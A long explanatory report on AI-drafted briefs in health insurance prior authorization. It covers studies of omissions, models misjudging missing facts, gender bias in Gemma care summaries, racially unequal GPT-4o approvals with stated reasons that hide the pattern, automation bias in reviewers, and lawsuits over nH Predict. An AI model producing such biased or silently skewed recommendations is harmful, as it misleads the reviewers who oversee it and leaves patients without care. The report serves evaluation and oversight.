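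The surest way to find omissions is to have someone who has not seen the brief read the record, list the facts that bear on each criterion, and then look for them in the brief. This is too slow for every request, so an insurer would do it for only a sample of requests. A quicker aid for daily work is a list of the pages from which the software took nothing, so that the reviewer can check those first.

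Collecting reports of missing facts in one place also helps. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses the same model for three kinds of summary. Staff on each task report only occasional omissions, and no pattern emerges. Once the hospital combines the reports, it sees that the model omits information when the input exceeds a certain length. An insurer could find the same fault by comparing omissions in short and long files.

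### A missing document read as an unmet criterion

A brief may mark a criterion "unmet" when the software simply lacks the document that would show it was met. For example, a policy may require a home assessment for a powered wheelchair, and the occupational therapist may have completed one but sent it separately. Sometimes the missing fact was never in any file. Mello and colleagues note that medical records often contain little about a patient's support at home, even though this can determine how much care she needs.

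The closest available test of how models handle such gaps is *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026), which used South Korea's national insurance rules for 74 drug regimens against cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. The study created three fictional patients for each regimen: one who met every condition, one who clearly failed a condition, and one who could not be judged because a necessary fact was missing. Cancer specialists and a utilization review nurse checked the 222 cases. Six models then received the official guideline and had to classify each case as "eligible", "ineligible" or "undeterminable".

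The models recognised 93% to 99% of the eligible cases and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones. They did much worse when a fact was missing. The table shows their answers for the 74 cases in which "undeterminable" was correct.

| Model | Undeterminable (correct) | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 33 | 0 |
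| GPT-5 Mini | 41 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 37 | 4 |

These results are evidence against the fear that language models tend to treat missing information as a reason to deny coverage. Across all six models, only 8 of 444 answers wrongly found the patient ineligible when a fact was missing, while 188 wrongly found her eligible, usually by treating her as meeting the condition. That error would cost the insurer money but would not deny the patient the drug.

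In an insurer's system, the same weakness could easily lead to denials instead. Seo and colleagues told the models that a missing fact is not a violation and gave them a separate answer to use when a fact was missing. Software that must recommend denial unless every criterion is marked as met treats a missing fact needed for a criterion as a reason to deny, as in the invented injection case. The Korean cases also listed the clinical facts neatly, unlike faxed records. Accuracy fell when the researchers converted the guideline from a PDF into plain text, and telling the models to check the conditions one by one made no significant difference.

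Tests outside insurance point to the same difficulty. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of medical judgement with incomplete information, models gave a premature conclusion more often than they withheld one needlessly. Reducing one error increased the other, so an insurer that makes its software more cautious should expect more requests for unnecessary documents. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth of its content, the share of cases in which the model identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

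Spelling out what the record must contain seems to help. Hölter and colleagues gave four models 14 billing items for which a required detail was missing. The models gave the right answer in 44 of 56 attempts with the documentation requirements listed, compared with 29 without them. However, the full design did not make every model more accurate overall. One model got 35 of 36 cases right when it did the whole task in one step but only 28 under the full design, which sometimes rejected a correct judgement because the model had not supplied a valid quotation. The test was small and used only fictional cases, with one run per model. Its evidence for listing the requirements is stronger than its evidence for the rest of the design.

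A reviewer can check a brief by looking for the sentence in the record that shows the patient fails the criterion. If the brief marks the wheelchair criterion "unmet" and nobody can find such a sentence, the correct label is "undocumented" and the next step is to look for the assessment. Before using the software, the insurer can test it by taking files that clearly qualify, removing one necessary page from each, and seeing whether the brief marks the criterion "undocumented" or "unmet".

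### Wording that plays down need

A brief may include the right facts and still make a patient seem less ill than she is. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested this with real records of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Rickman used a model to create male and female versions of each text, excluding records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, for a total of 29,616 summaries.

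Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on the study's main comparisons, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health when the same person was presented as a man. Its summaries used "complex" to describe men's circumstances or histories 167 times and women's 105 times. These extracts come from pairs of Gemma summaries whose source texts differed only in the person's sex.

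| Record about a man | Same record about a woman |
|---|---|
| "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |

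Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented the men's illnesses. A search for 54 medical terms across the summaries from all four models found only 18 invented mentions, fewer than one for every 1,600 summaries. The difference therefore came mainly from leaving out or blurring the women's conditions. A reviewer who looked up each statement in a woman's summary might find nothing false.

The study measured the wording of summaries and did not follow anyone's care, so it does not show that a woman received less help because of a summary. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, the other two dated from 2019, and the texts were at most 500 words long. The method remains useful, as does the finding that Llama 3 and Gemma behaved very differently despite their similar size and age. Because similar models can differ this much, an insurer has to test the one it uses.

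In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to act as an insurance reviewer with limited resources and choose how to rebuild a cancer patient's tongue. The options were a simple skin graft and a flap of living tissue from the forearm, which is expensive but often restores speech and swallowing better. Only the patient's personal details changed across 19,900 runs. Among 30-year-old men, the model approved the flap for 73% of Asian patients, 60% of White patients and 30% of Black patients.

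The pattern was not stable. When the prompt combined race with social status, the model approved the flap for 57% of wealthy Black patients and 24% of wealthy White ones. The prompt was deliberately vague about the tumour and forced a choice, whereas a real reviewer could ask for more information. When Wu and colleagues described the expected wound and stated that the flap should work better, approval rose to 98–100% for every combination of age, sex, race and social status they tested. Even with this addition, which more or less supplied the answer, the model approved the flap for only 60% of patients who used illegal drugs. The results suggest that personal details have most influence when clinical detail is thin, as it is likely to be in a poorly documented request.

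Reading the model's reasons would not have exposed the problem. GPT-4o never gave race or sex as a reason, and it sometimes wrote that race was irrelevant. The way to detect it is to run the same record twice with one personal detail changed, then compare the findings, recommendation and wording. A model's answers to the same question can vary, so this takes repeated runs on many records. The tools used to measure differences also need checking. Rickman discarded one tone-scoring program because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

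### Recommendations learned from past denials

When an insurer trains a predictive model on its own past decisions, every wrongful denial goes into the data as a correct answer. Mello and colleagues warn that AI can entrench past errors in this way. They also worry about tools that keep learning from what their users accept, since an uncorrected mistake can make later output worse.

Appeals remove only a few of these mistakes from the data. Even if an insurer updated its training data after every successful appeal, about nine in ten denials would still be treated as correct decisions at the 2024 Medicare Advantage appeal rates. Many of those denials probably were correct, but the insurer could not tell which ones from the data.

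Gartner reports, for example, that among state-regulated commercial plans in California, outside reviewers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug. A model trained on the insurers' first decisions could learn that such requests usually fail, while one trained on the outside reviewers' decisions for the same patients would learn that they usually succeed. None of these studies measured how many extra denials this mechanism causes in practice, so the number is unknown.

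Insurers usually test a model's accuracy by comparing its recommendations with their own past decisions. A model that copies those decisions will score highly even if they were wrong. To detect such errors, the insurer has to compare the model with the judgment of people who did not make the original decisions. It can ask independent clinicians to decide a sample of old requests again, without showing them the original outcome or the software's recommendation.

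Insurers can also compare the software's recommendations with decisions from external review. Gartner used such decisions to train models that predict whether an independent reviewer will overturn a denial, or report that the case description contains too little information. The tool is meant for patients, the people helping them and regulators, and it works from short descriptions that would never be enough to decide a request. Patients who reach external review are a small and persistent group, so their cases do not represent all denials. The decisions are most useful for choosing which denials to examine first. If outside reviewers overturn most denials of a particular treatment and the software still recommends denying it, the insurer should have clinicians re-examine those cases before it relies on the recommendation again.

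## How a draft sways the person who decides

A faulty brief harms a patient only if the reviewer accepts it. Insurers usually say that a person decides every medical denial and can reject what the software wrote. Governments have relied on the same safeguard for their own algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argued that they did so with hardly any evidence that people can do this checking. Researchers have since run experiments on doctors who receive AI drafts and advice, and the results are mixed.

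### Why a careful reviewer may sign a wrong denial

In the invented Nevada case, a physician opens a request for a second back injection. The brief marks one criterion "undocumented" and recommends denial, but the page that proves the patient qualifies is an unread scan at the back of the fax.

The first influence on her is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. She reads "deny" before any page of the record, so the clinic's phrase "good response to January injection" looks like a vague remark that confirms the gap. A physician who started with the clinic's note might have wondered where the pain scores were. The remedy is to read the record first and write down a provisional answer, if the software allows it. Resolving to keep an open mind is less reliable, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries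 shown alongside information from other users, found that the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked it as the stronger one. Many were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Unlike anchoring, which can come from any source, it depends on trust in the machine. Green describes two forms. In one, people fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when the physician never opens page 11 because nothing in the brief points to it. In the other, they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence in front of them. A reviewer can reduce both by checking every finding that a denial depends on, but she should not expect to be immune, since studies have found automation bias even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

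A brief that contains only some of the evidence would mislead even a reviewer with perfect judgement. She can correct for this only by going back to the record. A brief built around a list of criteria could also distract her from a fact that none of the criteria cover. In simulated court cases, risk scores similarly led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk than to other considerations, and Green notes that people shift their attention in this way without realising it.

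Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. If the software has already written the reasons for a denial, the physician can accept them in seconds, but to approve the injection she has to find the missing page and write her own reasons. She may also worry about her position. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that clinicians can feel legally and professionally exposed if they depart from a tool their institution presents as validated without documenting why. A determined reviewer can make the extra effort on one case, but over hundreds of cases, how much effort reviewers make depends on how the insurer designed the process.

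People rely too much on automated output when they are short of time, when the system appears technically advanced or when their institution endorses it, according to research cited by Madeira and colleagues. All three can be true at an insurer. Mello and colleagues say that claims staff often lack clinical expertise and work under extreme time pressure. They also report a worry that insurers push reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely. Because the insurer sets the workload and any targets, reviewers can't remove this pressure on their own.

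### The critique of human oversight

Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Among them he identifies three approaches, and he criticizes each one.

Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can satisfy these, at least on paper, by having someone click "accept". Others rely on an official's freedom to override the algorithm, but people often override it in the wrong cases. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake and frequently overrode advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

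The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which means the official must be able to override the algorithm, understand it and consider all relevant information. Green objects that most officials can already override the algorithm, that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people find it very hard to disregard a machine's answer once they have seen it. He also argues that oversight rules make a flawed tool seem safe to adopt and shift blame for its errors from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it.

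Green illustrates the confusion with *State v. Loomis*, a case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool has no purpose if it only accompanies decisions judges would have reached anyway, and that it must influence decisions to improve them. An insurer faces the same difficulty if it claims that briefs make denials more consistent and also leave the physician's judgement untouched. It could claim without contradiction that briefs only save reading time, but then it would have to show that the decisions stay the same.

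Green would keep people in these decisions. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. His survey of the evidence also includes an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation there found that staff overrode many of the software's errors.

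Much of the evidence he had was about scores, alerts and predictions. An AI-drafted brief contains written reasons and references, which might make it easier to check than a number, or more persuasive.

### Doctors who checked AI drafts

In the experiment closest to signing a brief, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

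The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports an average catch rate of about one-third among 20 doctors, meaning they noticed and corrected about one in three faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

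Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. An insurer that treats edits as proof of careful review would have judged those doctors careful.

The study was small and had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have missed the child's condition without a draft. But the doctors did miss errors they were well qualified to spot. The signs of ketoacidosis were in the patient's message, so they could have recognised it without any other document.

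*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial that tested whether training protects physicians from being misled by a model's errors. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the model's ordinary advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

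Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning at 84.9% with ordinary advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The second group received sound advice on three of its six cases, so if the faulty advice caused all the harm, it lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Physicians with ordinary advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. Both groups had AI, so the trial compares ordinary advice with partly faulty advice and does not show how the physicians would have done alone.

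Experience seems to help more than training did, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
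|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the table shows how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how any real product performs. Still, the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions, even with the image in front of them.

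### Drafts with references

Developers often present page references as the solution to this problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 46 physicians working in dermatology, most with years of experience. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their initial answer. This produced 736 pairs of decisions.

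Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The sources made a large difference when the AI and the physician disagreed, and these cases are the most useful for judging oversight.

| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the AI | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
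| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting a supported answer was sensible on average. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, and a physician already leaning towards the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. The numbers in the bottom row are also small.

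Despite these doubts, the finding applies directly to coverage decisions. The Nevada brief claims that the extent of relief is undocumented and cites the clinic's note, which does lack a figure. A physician who checks the note will find what the brief describes and may feel more confident in the denial.

Other kinds of explanation have not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy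 and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. Those who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, though the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points.

### People who do better with AI, and people who ignore it

Green's conclusion looks too sweeping if it means that people cannot work usefully with AI. Chanda and colleagues found nearly five helpful changes for every harmful one, and they argue that their physicians were telling good advice from bad, though imperfectly. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. In 9.1% of them, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 2.3% of the readings, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled.

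Trials of language models as diagnostic aids have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* lists one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their decisions about patient care but took more time. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it was used for the first opinion or the second. This is evidence against the idea that seeing the AI's answer first always does harm.

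Human checking can also remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a dictated note can compare it with the recording or her memory of the visit, but a coverage reviewer knows the patient only through the file.

People also reject good advice. In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong while the AI was right kept their own answer in 61 of 171 cases, or 36%. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reported that, for the weaker of the two types of AI it compared, the rate of trusting incorrect output was 27.4% and the rate of distrusting correct output was 52.9%.

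In daily practice, staff may ignore drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts offered for patient messages. The software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so low use does not necessarily mean distrust. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 message conversations found that drafts often missed the clinical context and needed correcting. This could add to doctors' work, and may be another reason drafts go unused.

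Distrusting a correct brief can harm a patient as much as trusting a wrong one. If the software correctly finds that a request meets every criterion but the nurse still sends it to a physician, the patient has to wait, and the physician may deny coverage that the software would have approved.

### How far the results apply to coverage review

Experiments on coverage reviewers appear to be scarce, and Mello and colleagues say that concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance is scarce too. The doctors in these studies were diagnosing patients or answering their messages. Some differences between those tasks and coverage review suggest that reviewers would do better, while others suggest they would do worse.

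Coverage reviewers have the advantage of written criteria, such as "at least 50% less pain for at least three months," which is a more definite test than most diagnoses offer. A reviewer who handles back injections every day may also learn where the briefs tend to fail. Unlike a doctor working through written cases, a reviewer can ask the clinic for more documents.

An insurer's reviewer has less to check a draft against than the doctors in the experiments did. An experienced doctor can tell from general knowledge that a draft has misjudged a sick child, but can't know without reading the file that a physiotherapist recorded a pain score of 3 on page 11. Few patients appeal, so the reviewer seldom learns that a denial was wrong. The doctors in the experiments also had no obvious reason to prefer one answer, while a denial saves an insurer money, at least in the short run. Stanford Health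 Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* lists incentives, along with time and expertise, among the things that reviewers may lack.

The error rate differs too. Researchers put errors into 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the faulty-advice group's cases in the Pakistani trial. If an insurer's briefs are wrong less often, they will mislead reviewers about fewer patients overall, but reviewers may also become less alert. Biro and colleagues suggest this happened even in their short exercise, because most of the drafts were sound.

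Automation bias makes people more likely to do whatever the software recommends, whether that is to approve or to deny. A reviewer who trusted the language models in the South Korean cancer drug test, for example, would mostly have erred towards approval.

The Home Office's asylum trial is closer to coverage decisions than any of the medical experiments, because officials used AI summaries to decide individual cases under written rules. Its result was reassuring, but it applies only to summaries that specialists had already screened.

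Together, the studies indicate that even skilled reviewers who try hard will very likely miss a substantial share of wrong recommendations. Each insurer would have to measure its own catch rate, because the studies do not establish one for insurers and the one-third rate for patient messages should not be used as an estimate.

### Preconceived answers and unaided mistakes

Mello and colleagues would keep AI summaries out of cases that might be denied, because a summary alone could give reviewers a preconceived answer. If they are right, removing a draft's recommendation to deny would not be enough to keep it from swaying the reviewer.

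Evidence from outside medicine makes this plausible. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Some also saw an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and they reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to the summary's than people who saw no summary. But forming an opinion on a public issue is a much looser task than applying a coverage policy, and the participants had no duty to examine the sources.

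Reviewers also make mistakes without AI. A tired reviewer with a 200-page file might overlook the physiotherapist's note. Stanford Health Policy, in its account of the same research, acknowledges that human reviewers and older algorithms both make frequent errors. Expert judgement can be inconsistent even when the experts take their time. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

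This is a good reply, and it means that AI-assisted reviewers should be compared with real reviewers, who also make mistakes. But fatigue is a weaker argument for briefs than it seems, because a reviewer who is too tired to read a long file well will also check a brief badly. Medical Economics lists burnout and workload among the possible reasons why doctors missed the errors in AI drafts.

A hypothetical example shows how both sides can have a point. Suppose reviewers working alone decide 80 of 100 requests correctly. With a sound brief they are right 95% of the time, and with a faulty one 40%. If 10 of the 100 briefs are faulty, the reviewers make an average of 4.5 mistakes on the sound briefs and 6 on the faulty ones. The total falls from 20 mistakes to 10.5, so the insurer could truthfully say it had almost halved its errors. On these figures, briefs would reduce overall accuracy only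 if more than 27% of them were faulty. But the ten patients with faulty briefs would receive six wrong decisions, compared with about two from reviewers working alone, assuming those cases were no harder than the rest.

It therefore matters who those ten patients are, since people with long or messy records may get most of the faulty briefs. Reviewers who work without a brief may also make different mistakes from one another, so a second reader would have a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. That chance is smaller if both readers start from the same brief, because a page it leaves out is missing for both of them.

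## What the lawsuits against insurers show

Experiments on coverage reviewers are scarce, but lawsuits, a Senate inquiry and a journalistic investigation have revealed how some large American insurers combine software with human approval. They concern three systems. nH Predict estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. PxDx allegedly let Cigna's doctors sign denials in batches. EviCore, a company that reviews requests for insurers, uses a scoring system to choose which requests its staff examine.

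None of these tools is reported to have written a prose brief. They matter because a person formally made each denial, but the software's output may already have determined the outcome. Much of what follows is allegation, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software made the decisions in place of a person.

### nH Predict at UnitedHealth

Many older patients are too weak to go home after a fall or a stroke, so they go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and rehabilitation. For those in a Medicare Advantage plan, the plan decides whether to pay for the admission and, later, when to stop paying. UnitedHealthcare gives much of this work to naviHealth, which also serves other insurers. UnitedHealth Group owns both companies.

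nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the newsletter hostile to insurers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, describes one such estimate. For a patient who entered a facility on 3 June 2019, a naviHealth document projected 16.6 days, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said the denial came on day 17. UnitedHealth says it began using the tool a month after that admission, so the patient may have had a different insurer.

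According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators work with patients and facilities. These nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals can approve care but cannot deny it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's information and decides.

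The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The suit alleges that UnitedHealth broke its contract with patients by using the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians.

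The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the complaint. The figure is an allegation about the share of appealed denials that were reversed. An error rate for the tool would compare the days it predicted with the days patients turned out to need. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, and people who appeal are not typical, so these figures can't establish what share of all denials were wrong.

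STAT, a health news outlet, reported on internal naviHealth documents. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary, they set a goal for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees who missed it risked discipline. For a patient with a 16.6-day estimate, 1% is about four hours. Such a target would leave almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, she could offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one, which has little to do with what either of them needs.

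UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict helps patients and care teams plan, and it calls the idea that the tool makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise". Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, adds that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth also argues that federal Medicare law overrides the patients' claims, that the patients did not complete the required appeals, and that they sued the wrong party (*Joint Status Report*, 2025).

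UnitedHealth's description of the process and the reported target could both be accurate. When a patient reaches the estimated date, the coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a physician. If approving more days counts against her, she has a reason to refer, even though she never denies anything. The physician may then review the case conscientiously, but he sees it because a coordinator under pressure chose not to approve more days. It would help to know how often physicians approved the referred cases, and whether that changed after the target was introduced.

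### What the Lokken case can settle

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but let two continue: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The company stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and the surviving claims depend on whether it kept that promise.

This makes the case narrower than most accounts suggest. The patients could win by showing that software in effect made the decisions, and UnitedHealth could win by showing that physicians actually did, regardless of how accurate the software's estimates were.

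In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over material on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and physicians, files from its internal AI review board, and any savings it projected from buying naviHealth. These records could confirm or disprove the reported target. But the court did not require the company to turn over the tool's data, rules or source code, which outsiders would need to test its accuracy. It deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

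The patients want damages for the premiums they say they overpaid, because they were promised one kind of review and allegedly received another. In August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which customers generally cannot challenge a price that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients say the company had known of their theory for years.

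The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed on behalf of everyone affected. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for that. Under its timetable, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### The Senate report

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The subcommittee's figures for UnitedHealthcare show that a steep rise in one kind of denial can go unnoticed in a company's total.

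| Requests to UnitedHealthcare for prior authorization | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The ninefold rise in the last row is weaker evidence of what nH Predict did than critics often claim, because the figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about stopping payment for patients already in a facility. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm made no decisions on admission. A January 2022 company presentation suggests otherwise. It describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. The company says the presentation is wrong if it implies that the tool decided admissions.

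The timing also does not show how much the tool affected denial rates. UnitedHealth started using nH Predict in July 2019, but the subcommittee treats 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these admissions. A new management company can bring different staff, questions and habits as well as different software, and the denial rates would reflect all of these changes combined.

UnitedHealth told the court in a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy, or for long-term acute care hospitals. The patients produced no evidence to the contrary. Yet UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, against an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, according to figures from federal inspectors in a July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee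 on Investigations (2026). If the sworn statement is right, some of UnitedHealthcare's highest denial rates arose without nH Predict.

According to the same letter, UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of skilled nursing admission requests in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022, and reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients appealed. For people who already lived in nursing homes, naviHealth's denial rate was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. These figures are good reasons to look at how naviHealth handles requests, but they do not show which part of its process is responsible for the denials.

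Two lesser-known UnitedHealthcare tools in the 2024 report are more like an AI-drafted brief than nH Predict is. One, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, was presented to a company committee in April 2021. It points a nurse or doctor to the main evidence in a request, and in testing it cut review time by six to ten minutes. According to the committee's minutes, it was never a valid basis for approving or denying a case, and the reviewer had to verify the evidence personally.

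The other was a model that approved some requests automatically and held the rest for review. Its factors included how often the company denied that type of service, the potential for fraud or waste, and the labour an automatic approval would save. These factors describe the service more than the patient. In early tests, reviews were faster and the denial rate was higher. According to the minutes, the rate was higher because the original reviewers had missed contrary evidence.

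That explanation may well be correct, since a tool that finds an overlooked test result can properly turn an approval into a denial. But a tool that is better at finding evidence against a request than evidence for it would also raise the denial rate, even though every additional denial would be supported by a genuine document. To tell which had happened, the company would have had to search just as hard for evidence in the patients' favour that reviewers had missed.

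### nH Predict at Humana

Humana has had a contract with naviHealth since August 2017. The contract covered a tool then called LiveSafe and later nH Predict, which produced the same kind of estimate. Under a 2020 Humana policy, clinicians who use such technology keep the authority to decide.

The same legal team that sued UnitedHealth filed a case against Humana a month later, in December 2023. The plaintiffs, who include the estate of JoAnne Barrows, allege that Humana cut off payment for rehabilitation based on "rigid and unrealistic predictions" instead of doctors' recommendations, Healthcare Dive reported. As in the UnitedHealth case, they claim that 90% of appeals succeed and that 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

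Much less is on record about Humana's use of the tool. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence of how far the company used automation to deny requests. It suggested that Humana gave contractors such as naviHealth more freedom to leave people out of decisions, but the evidence for this was thin. It was largely the wording of a policy that used the term "augmented" intelligence for Humana's own staff and "artificial" intelligence for contractors.

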